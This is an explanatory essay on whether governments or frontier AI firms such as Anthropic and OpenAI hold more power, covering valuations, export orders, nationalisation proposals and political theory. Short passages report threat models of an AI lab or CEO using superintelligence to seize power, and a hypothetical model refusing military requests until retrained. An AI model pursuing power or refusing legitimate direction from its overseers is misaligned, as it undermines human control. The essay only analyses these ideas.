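# Governments and Frontier AI Firms: Who Holds Power over Whom

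## The firms, the money and what power over a firm means

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments regulate these companies, buy their products for offices and armies, and decide on the permits, power lines and trade rules they need. The companies pay taxes, know things about the technology that officials do not, and can choose where to build and whom to serve. Observers disagree about which side has more power. Some think the state still has final authority, some think the companies have grown beyond its control, and others think the two are merging.

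The question arises largely because of who pays for the technology. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that public money drove nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, whereas private firms now drive AI. He compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The comparison is rough because it excludes military spending and sets research spending against investment of every kind. Even so, only an enormous correction would close a gap of more than thirty to one.

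### The firms and their suppliers

A frontier AI firm trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. The five American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75 per cent in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent.

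These firms depend on chip makers and cloud hosts. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, Micron makes memory, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres. Google also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it invests in Anthropic. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it sold a further $26.0 billion worth privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an affiliate of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Much of Anthropic's spending goes back to companies like these, which gives suppliers and investors power over the firm that doesn't depend on any government.

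### What the firms are worth

Anthropic is publicly traded, but OpenAI is not. Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised about $93.5 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described it as the largest initial public offering in history. The previous record belonged to SpaceX, which listed in June with a value of about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of what SpaceX sells is rockets and satellite internet, so that figure is a poor guide to what xAI is worth. Google and Meta earn their money mainly from advertising, so their market values are also poor guides to what their AI businesses are worth.

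OpenAI applied for a listing in June and expected to complete it within the year. It now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. In the meantime it is seeking private money, which has become harder to raise. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was asking for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. It had secured a first $11 billion of that by early November, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* noted. OpenAI's last completed round, in March, valued it at $852 billion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

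American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish its accounts. Anthropic's figures therefore come from a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) both draw on that filing. OpenAI's figures mostly come from press reports citing unnamed people who have seen them. In the table, "confirmed" marks a figure from a filing or a public share price, and "reported" marks one from the press. Anthropic's latest share price comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the two rival estimates of OpenAI's sales come from Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

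| Measure | Figure | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, market value | about $1.63 trillion | 3 December 2026 | confirmed | CNA |
| Anthropic, run rate | about $68 billion | July to September 2026 | confirmed quarterly revenue, times four | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, spending commitments | about $895.4 billion | filing of 2 November 2026 | confirmed | Nolan |
| OpenAI, last completed valuation | $852 billion | March 2026 | reported | Sky News Arabia |
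| OpenAI, valuation now sought | $1.25 trillion | 1 December 2026 | reported, round unfinished | Exame |
| OpenAI, run rate | about $50 billion or $70 billion | end of September 2026 | reported, accounts conflict | Gulf News |
| SpaceX with xAI, value at offer price | about $1.77 trillion | June 2026 | confirmed | The Tech Portal |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It makes a fast-growing company's revenue look higher because it treats the best month or quarter so far as if it had lasted twelve months. OpenAI took in about $10 billion from July to September, which makes $40 billion a year. It told investors that its run rate at the end of September was roughly $50 billion, but it expects to book only $35 billion for all of 2026. These figures can all be true. The competing figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's run rate is harder to believe because, if it came from September's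 sales, that month would have brought in $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also requires care because the two firms have historically calculated revenue differently, as The Straits Times noted.

Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, which can be counted in more than one way. According to The Tech Portal, a price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company has promised to staff and others. Most headlines in November used the larger number. The $1.63 trillion figure of 3 December appears to use the smaller count, so comparing it with $1.5 trillion understates the rise in the share price, which was 47 per cent.

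### Wealth that exists and wealth that people expect

Revenue is the most certain of these figures. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. The firm still made an operating loss of $567 million, which Nolan attributes mainly to computing capacity bought at short notice and high prices. OpenAI's operating loss over the same period was about $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including the shares it gives to staff.

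Share values are also real, but in a weaker sense. A firm can pay employees with its shares and buy other companies with them, and an owner can borrow against them. But nobody could sell the whole company at the price of the last trade, and that price moves. Anthropic's stock reached $115.10 on its first day, fell to $73.85 within a week and rose to $122.18 eight days later. If the number of shares did not change, the company's value rose by about $645 billion from that low to the December high. More such falls would be normal. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprint of a CBS report, cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest offerings ever, in which more than half the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

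A government that hopes to tax these firms' wealth, or fears disturbing it, is largely dealing with expectations. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times what it expects for 2026. Anthropic has contracts that commit it to pay $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, which is about thirteen times its current run rate. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Paying the rest depends on growth that has not happened yet.

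### Four routes to power over a firm

The offering made Anthropic worth more than JPMorgan Chase or Walmart, but its size alone does not show whether it can refuse an order from Washington. Political scientists commonly use a definition of power that goes back to Robert Dahl in the 1950s, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On 2 December 2026, according to CNA, Anthropic and other technology firms backed federal guidance that urges organisations to adopt new encryption standards. This agreement is not evidence that either the government or the firms have power over the other unless one side would have preferred something else.

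Power in this sense can travel by command, purchase, ownership or dependence.

The most familiar kind of power is command backed by law. A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant can order the kitchen to close, and the police can enforce the order. For AI firms, the American government's tools of command include export controls, which bar sending a product or technology to named foreign places or persons without a licence, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to put defence orders first. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public until the SEC declared its registration effective on 18 November. A firm has no police, so it can command a government only through another part of the state, by suing and winning a court order.

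Governments can also influence AI firms less openly, as customers. A large buyer can get a product changed by mentioning that it could buy elsewhere. The United States can go further by designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, a finding that the supplier endangers national security. This bars the supplier from certain government work, which makes the government's refusal to buy closer to a command. Firms can influence governments in the same way, by refusing to sell or by selling only on conditions. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, was fundamentally about the terms of a sale.

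Owning shares in a firm can give power over it, as when a grandmother holds most of the shares in a family shop and can replace the manager. A state nationalises a company when it takes it over entirely or takes direct control of it. A state can also acquire a golden share, which lets it veto named decisions, or hold ordinary shares through a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the budget or to citizens. People call it soft nationalisation when a government controls a private firm's main decisions through contracts, security rules and approvals without owning any of it.

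In the frontier firms, though, owning a large part of the shares often does not bring control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. An investor who bought every Anthropic share on the Nasdaq still could not outvote the founders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 per cent of the votes, according to Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. The power a government would gain by buying shares in a firm therefore depends on the rights attached to them. A firm can hardly gain power over a government this way, since no government sells shares in itself. The nearest it can come is to own something the government depends on, such as the data centre that holds its records.

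A town council that depends on one large factory repairs the factory road first, without the owner asking. A firm has structural power when officials favour it in this way because they fear the economic loss if it invests less or leaves. It has this influence without lobbying. Leverage is a broader term for anything one side can give, withhold or threaten to change the other's conduct. Governments have plenty of leverage over AI firms, which need electricity, building permits and visas for foreign researchers. A firm that has not yet chosen a site for a data centre can make governments compete for it, but once the centre is built the firm cannot move it, and the host government gains leverage. Economists call this shift the obsolescing bargain.

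Firms can also exploit dependence openly. Renta writes that Delaware, where many large American companies register, changed its company law in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies' registration elsewhere. Her group campaigns against such changes, and the order of events does not prove that the threats caused this one. But Delaware gets part of its revenue from company fees, so it had a clear reason to take the threats seriously. Segal suggests that AI firms could go further and cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation, but he gives no example of this happening.

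Dependence on knowledge is harder to see. Segal also observes that the leading labs understand their technology better than the regulators do. A regulator that has to learn its subject from the firms it oversees may end up serving them, which is known as regulatory capture. Governments sometimes choose to become dependent, as when they favour a company, known as a national champion, with money, protection or contracts so that it will serve national aims. Once the government's plans depend on that company, letting it fail would harm both.

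### Which part of the state

When people say "the government wants" something, they usually overlook a disagreement within government. In the United States, at least five actors matter: the president, the federal agencies, Congress, the courts and the states.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how differently parts of the same government can treat a firm. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the armed forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a piece of investor research that cites the court's order. In November the SEC let the firm's record share sale go ahead. The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, so its decision did not address the Pentagon's complaint.

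The president appoints the heads of most agencies and can direct much of what they do, which makes the executive branch the fastest part of the state and the one most subject to a single person's wishes. But the president cannot pass laws or spend money that Congress has not granted. Congress is slow, but it can rewrite the rules for everyone and override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. It affects the firms even when it has passed nothing. AI stocks swung sharply in the weeks before Anthropic's debut, and a CBS report carried by Ya Libnan attributed this partly to fear of a Democratic-led crackdown after the November midterm elections.

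The states write most company law, but they compete for companies, which weakens each state's power over them. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. Renta reports that Texas has since changed its law to let companies prevent shareholders from suing insiders unless those shareholders hold a very large block of stock.

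## The case that governments keep the last word

In November 2021 Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, disputed the claim that technology firms had become rivals to states. He argued that people turn to their government in an emergency, not to the head of Apple. The number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because peoples without a state still want one. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints passages from his Foreign Policy column in which he also points out that corporations owe their legal privileges to governments. One is limited liability, which means shareholders can lose only what they invested. Another is Section 230, an American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

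Walt wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared, but people who think governments keep the last word over AI firms still reason much as he did. Their argument has four steps:

1. A firm's offices, machines, money and staff sit on some state's territory and under its law.
2. On that territory only the state may use force, seize property, jail executives and close borders.
3. So the firm's freedom lasts only as long as the state tolerates it.
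4. The more a technology matters to security, the less private control over it a state will tolerate.

The claim about security needs its own evidence because it is a prediction about what a state will do, while the claims about territory and force are about what a state can do.

Hardly anyone disputes the point about territory. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, thinks technology firms have taken over part of the state's role, but he grants in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that corporations could not exist without the laws and money that states provide. A firm that operates in many countries is "beholden to multiple governments", Craig Kafura of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs told the Star Tribune's *Rash Report* in 2021.

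Walt illustrates state power with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which lost its supply of advanced chips when a government blocked the sales. AI firms are vulnerable to the same kind of block. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide such a site from the government that supplies its power. Belfield accepts that his case weakens if developers learn to train top models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small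 sites.

### Why a state would stop tolerating private control

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied the argument to Anthropic in March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared powerful AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson reasons that if Amodei is right, Anthropic cannot expect to control how a government uses its models any more than a private maker of nuclear weapons could. According to a summary of his essay *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), Thompson thinks the United States will not let an independent centre of power develop within its borders, and that if Anthropic does not accept a subordinate place, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) makes clear that he is describing how power works and does not endorse the Pentagon's conduct. In *Higher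 Powers and Lower Macs*, Thompson calls the firm's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable and misaligned with reality".

An army might object to a supplier's conditions even if it agreed with all of them. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a July 2026 Hudson Institute report, Fried explains that a supplier who may suspend service in a crisis is a weak point in a military operation, whatever the supplier's motives. Phrases such as "human in the loop" are also vague, so whoever interprets them holds real authority. If several firms set their own limits, an operation could satisfy one firm's rules and break another's.

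Thompson's argument depends heavily on comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the comparison because the same chips also run video games and medical imaging. If AI is more like general computing than like a bomb, a state has reason to take over certain military and cyber uses and leave the rest of the business alone. The essay also warns that the comparison could become self-fulfilling, because executives who describe their products as weapons give officials a reason to treat them that way.

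Some executives have gone further and asked publicly whether they should be in charge at all. Shortly after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic, and just after OpenAI signed its own defence contract, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a public debate on whether elected governments or private companies should have more power over advanced AI. He wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. David Wroe, who quotes the remark in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, agrees that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can claim, because the state answers to all its people.

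Altman was not offering to hand over OpenAI. He also said that a "close partnership" between governments and AI companies was very important, according to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*. In November 2025, when investors were asking how OpenAI would pay for its plans, he had suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure, according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). A firm with enormous computing bills has an obvious interest in public money. Wroe gives good reasons for a state to want the last word, but reasons why a state ought to control AI are not evidence that it does.

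### Forecasts and proposals of a takeover

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations of what AI could do, such as hacking critical systems, to change attitudes in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

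Aschenbrenner gave two main reasons. He thought it mad to let a chief executive command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he doubted that any private company could keep its models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence. He expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it had been before. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of the country's annual output. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein warned the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

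His deadline has not passed, but parts of the forecast can be compared with events up to early December 2026. The alarm he predicted came roughly on time. In April Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected partners because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The predicted consolidation has not happened. The labs remain separate competitors, private investors are paying for most of the chips, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public. Congress has passed no law to control the firms since Amodei called for oversight in September, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

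Aschenbrenner's prediction will also be hard to prove wrong because it is so broad. He wrote that the project might be "literal nationalization" or might look like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are private companies with shareholders.

The event that best supports him is an order the American government gave Anthropic on June 12th, three days after the firm released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fried reports that the firm complied even though it thought the order unjustified, which fits Dahl's definition of power. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its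 safeguards and give the government access to future models before release.

It was also much less than a takeover, which fits a rival forecast better. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that a new Manhattan Project was unlikely because AI had over $1 trillion of private funding, involved tens of thousands of people, and was built into the businesses of companies too large to buy. The essay expected the government to tighten its control gradually, in response to security concerns. It listed thirteen kinds of lever, from inspections and customer checks to security clearances, special taxes and shareholdings. In this forecast, officials could use these to get what they wanted without owning the companies outright, and would turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort.

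A Cairo Review essay describes a similar path in stages. The government first demands information about the models, then requires its permission for some training or releases, and later draws the firms into classified work and takes priority on their computing capacity. Outright seizure would follow only if all this failed, or after a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough or a catastrophic cyberattack. The essay expects Beijing, which already has more ways to direct its firms, to steer them rather than seize them.

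The Cairo Review says soft nationalisation is "already underway" in the United States. Whether that is true depends on what an executive order of 2 June requires, and accounts of the order conflict. Fried writes that firms must show the government their newest models before release. The Cairo Review describes a voluntary 30-day window for testing and says the order explicitly rejects licensing. It also says several executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access regardless of the order's wording, which may explain why the accounts differ. But early access to a model does not give the government control of a firm's main decisions. The June cut-off came closer to that kind of control but lasted only weeks.

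Others want the government to go much further. In August 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed public ownership if investors lose faith in the two firms. By October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), was calling for it without waiting for a crash. Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both floated the milder idea of government shareholdings, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer counters that every technological revolution brings calls for political control, always in the name of safety or fairness.

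### What it would cost to use the power

*What Happens if America Nationalizes AI* points out that if a president decided to take over a frontier firm, the Constitution would require the government to compensate its owners. At early December's share price, Anthropic alone would cost well over a trillion dollars. Milder measures can also lead to claims for compensation, because American courts sometimes treat a very restrictive rule as a seizure, known as a regulatory taking. Under the Penn Central test, they consider how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of action the government took. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that compulsory licences, caps on computing or forced sharing of models could all lead to such claims if they made private AI development unprofitable.

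Courts can also order the executive to stop, as one did in August over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A defender of the argument from sovereignty can reply that a court is part of the state, so the state still had the last word. That is true, but it weakens the conclusion, because a firm that can use one part of the state against another may keep its freedom even when the president will not tolerate it.

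A stronger reply is that a government sufficiently afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles. When a reader of *Soft Nationalization* made this argument, Cheng and Katzke answered that most policymakers do not share that fear, and that officials would spend several years trying lesser measures before they did. Events so far support their answer. In October 2026 a Common Dreams opinion article, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, complained that no American authority had the legal power to halt a dangerous frontier model. In June the government had settled for an export control aimed at foreign users.

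On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress let the government block the training or release of models. The White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's wider plan, which includes compulsory audits, as "regulatory capture", because large labs could afford the costs and small companies could not. The government seems to lack the will to take this power more than the ability. But the view that governments keep the last word cannot be proved wrong if every intervention counts as evidence for it and every failure to intervene is treated as toleration. Testing it requires cases where a government wants something and a firm resists.

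The most practical objection concerns the staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab engineer jhallard assumes that the state can rewrite any law it likes and asks what it could then get from a lab. In this thought experiment, the government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model, which falls behind its rivals within months. It then obtains the latest model, which refuses some military requests, and compels the firm to train the refusals out. The work takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped working late, and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors become alarmed and customers gradually leave. Eventually the government has to guarantee the firm's debts, and the company it controls no longer leads the field.

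No government has tried this, so the story shows only what could happen, but some of its premises are solid. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to quit. Meta hired top people with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote in 2026, still had not caught up with the leading American labs. That suggests a good team is hard to assemble even when recruits are willing.

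The objection applies mainly when a government wants a firm to produce something, because forbidding is easier. In June Washington needed Anthropic only to switch two models off, which did not require anyone there to work hard or believe in the order. Unhappy researchers are a much smaller problem for officials who mostly want a veto over dangerous releases than for officials who want the best military AI in the world. The objection does apply to Aschenbrenner's project, because its purpose is to build superintelligence before China does.

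The staff's bargaining power may not last either, because all the frontier labs are trying to automate their research. jhallard argues that a firm dependent on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, whereas one run by fifteen executives and many machines looks like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have decades of practice in handling. A government could therefore wait and gain control far more easily later. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government. He added in a footnote that the chief executive would not even need the employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them.

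## The case that the firms have outgrown governments

Ian Bremmer is the best-known defender of the view that technology firms are outgrowing states, though he concedes that corporations need the laws and money that states provide. Political scientists call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on how many powerful states dominate it. In October 2021 Bremmer added "technopolar" to these terms. He explained in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021) that big technology companies are increasingly geopolitical actors themselves.

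Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in 1977, arguing that elected officials have to court business because jobs and growth depend on it. His argument implies that governments could control the firms but are afraid of losing jobs and growth, whereas Bremmer's implies that governments struggle to control them even when they try.

### A world the companies run

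Bremmer argues that technology companies built the digital world, own the equipment it runs on and write its rules. They can enforce those rules without police or courts by closing accounts. As people move more of their work, shopping and politics online, those rules govern more of their lives.

Bremmer's main example in 2021 was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. He wrote for GZERO Media that Congress and the courts were powerless to respond, while Facebook and Twitter quickly removed President Trump from their services. Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used. No government told the companies to act. But the example shows less than Bremmer claims. The companies took away Trump's online audience for a while, but they could not remove him from office, and the state kept the power to punish or pardon the rioters.

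The war in Ukraine gave Bremmer a stronger case. In 2022 SpaceX kept the country online with Starlink, its satellite internet service. Months later Ukraine asked for coverage in Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, as Bremmer recounts in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. This was plainly power over Ukraine in Dahl's sense. It proves less about power over the United States. Bremmer writes in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs, that the Pentagon's "entreaties" failed to move Musk, but the Pentagon was only asking, so his refusal doesn't show whether the US government could have compelled him.

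Bremmer thinks AI has widened the companies' lead. Advanced models need computing power, data and specialist staff that only a handful of firms have. Those firms decide what their models can do and who may use them. He argues that rules for today's models would be out of date by the time a government had written them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview fits his account, because a private company chose who could use the model first.

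Segal adds that firms could set technical and safety standards that limit what governments can later require. He also warns that a lab with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, though nobody can test this claim yet.

So far, though, governments have been able to exert power over the companies' territory more easily than the thesis implies. In June, an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models for all their users. China is an even bigger problem for the thesis. In 2021 Bremmer wrote that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had taken over functions of the state, just as American companies had. By 2025 he accepted that Beijing had total control of its technology sector. He traced this control to the crackdown on Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2020, a year before his original article.

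Bremmer has revised the thesis. In 2021 he imagined that companies might break free of national borders, states might take back control in a technological cold war, or companies might replace states altogether. In 2025 he wrote that none of these had quite happened. American companies increasingly shape national policy, Chinese companies serve the Communist Party, and most other countries have to align with one side or the other. He also acknowledged that AI, unlike earlier internet businesses, needs state backing to grow, which undercuts the claim that the firms have outgrown governments.

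By July 2026, Bremmer was arguing in *Why AI needs a global referee* that neither the technology companies nor the American government could govern AI alone. One reason he gave was that many startups already use Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly competitive. Those models put some users outside the American government's control, but they also weaken the American firms, whose customers can switch to them.

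### Growth and the fear of losing it

Lindblom's argument is about market economies, in which private owners decide how much to invest and where, so it does not require a separate digital world. If a reform lowers the profit owners expect, many will invest less, even if nobody organises a protest. Some people then lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Politicians expect this, so they avoid the reform.

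Lindblom later called this a "punishing recoil". The political theorist Colin Farrelly illustrates it in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), a blog post about Lindblom's 1982 article, by asking why a government does not double the minimum wage overnight. He notes that in Lindblom's account the market holds change back without completely stopping it. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same privileged position in Tesla's dealings with Brandenburg, the German state where it opened a factory.

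The theory predicts that officials will be most lenient with AI firms where the economy depends most on AI spending, and where the firms have not yet spent the money. A governor who wants data centres to pay more for electricity may drop the idea before any company complains.

One objection is that business often loses. Democracies have passed safety rules and workers' rights that employers opposed. In the 1980s the political scientist David Vogel criticised the idea of structural power because there was no evidence that business always got what it wanted. According to *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020), later scholars responded with the weaker claim that governments and business depend on each other, with a balance of power that varies between countries, periods and firms.

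The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test. Congress may have failed to act on AI because of the firms' structural power, or simply because its members cannot agree. A better test would compare American states that are competing for data centres with similar states that are not.

Structural power also protects an industry better than it protects any one firm. If the government drives Anthropic out of a market and OpenAI builds the same data centres, the economy loses little. Lindblom's theory can explain why officials would hesitate to tax or restrict all the AI firms at once, but structural power gives Anthropic much less protection in a dispute of its own with the Pentagon.

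### Users who vote

Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen think Lindblom's mechanism doesn't fully explain the power of technology companies. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own services because of a new regulation, yet politicians still defer to them. Culpepper and Thelen attribute this to what they call platform power, which comes from users. People like these services and need them in their daily lives, and they also vote, so a politician who threatens a service can expect opposition from its users.

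To rally the public against regulation, a firm needs people to both depend on it and love it. People depend on their electricity company but do not love it, so they are glad when the state keeps its prices down. They love Lego but could live without it. They both depend on Amazon and love it. Uber went further and added a button to its app that let passengers protest to city officials when a city proposed rules the company disliked. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes how Google used its services in Australia to lobby citizens against laws that would make it pay for news.

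Users do not always take the company's side. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that Uber drivers were evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The largest Danish union made comic videos about a driver called Poul Uberman, which received over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen argue that the campaign made Danes think as taxpaying citizens, whereas Uber wanted them to think as customers. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance had a similar effect. Europeans learned that intelligence agencies were getting data from the companies whose services they used, and their anger helped strengthen the European Union's privacy law.

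A platform's popularity also has less influence on unelected officials. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India, but the telecoms regulator ruled against it in February 2016. Culpepper and Thelen therefore expect courts and competition authorities to be the greatest threat to platform power.

Chatbots could give AI firms the same kind of power if enough voters come to rely on them for work or school. The June order is a poor test of this because the two models had been out for only three days and people could switch to others. Easy switching also weakens the firms' position, since a voter who can replace Claude with ChatGPT in a minute has little reason to fight for Anthropic. Public opinion may also have turned against AI. GZERO Media, introducing Bremmer's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), calls AI one of the most politically charged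 issues in America. People who worry about their jobs or electricity bills are likely to think about AI much as the Danes thought about Uber.

### Asking the firms what the rules should be

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited Sam Altman to "tell us what rules to implement". Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* includes the exchange and traces governments' dependence on private expertise to the 1980s and 1990s, when many began to hand their computing to contractors. Officials who no longer ran these systems gradually lost the ability to judge them and had to hire more outside help. By the time powerful AI arrived, most of the people who understood it worked for the companies selling it. In September 2023, 13 of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on regulating AI were technology chief executives.

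Universities might have offered independent advice, but they depend on the companies too. Industry released 51 major machine learning models in 2023 and academia released 15. Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She writes in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that large firms have influenced AI research for over a decade, including what earns a researcher prestige and a good career. She says that because governments have not regulated AI together, companies have been able to create their own forums for setting standards, which become the centre of the industry's governance.

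Dependence on the firms' knowledge could therefore change what officials want, as well as what they can do. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for this kind of influence in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same moves in both. Each man denies being a prophet but goes on to prophesy, presents powerful AI as the next stage of history, and admits some risks within a hopeful story. Each also implies that his firm is indispensable, without dwelling on its being a business. Barkett argues that outsiders now find it hard to dispute such stories because so few can see how the systems work. But a close reading of two essays cannot show whether any official believed these stories.

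Officials do not automatically believe what firms tell them. Sacks, for example, dismissed Amodei's plan for AI oversight. Rival firms also give conflicting advice, which helps officials notice when a firm is arguing for its own interests. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents. Oxford Political Review itself cites Google's defeat in a major American antitrust case as a sign that governments can still push back.

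How much officials need to know also depends on what they are trying to do. They did not have to understand Mythos 5 to have it switched off. Judging whether Anthropic's new safeguards were good enough was harder, and without their own tests they would have had to rely on the firm's assessment. Anthropic reportedly agreed to give the government access to future models before release, but that would help only if the government has people who can test them.

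### What the comparison with countries leaves out

People who think firms rival states often point to the firms' size. In the master's thesis *Digital Sovereigns*, Bollerman (2024) calls the largest technology companies "quasi-nation states" and repeats a popular comparison in which Apple, at about $3 trillion, is richer than 96 per cent of the world. The comparison sets Apple's market value beside gross domestic product (GDP), which is what a country produces in a year.

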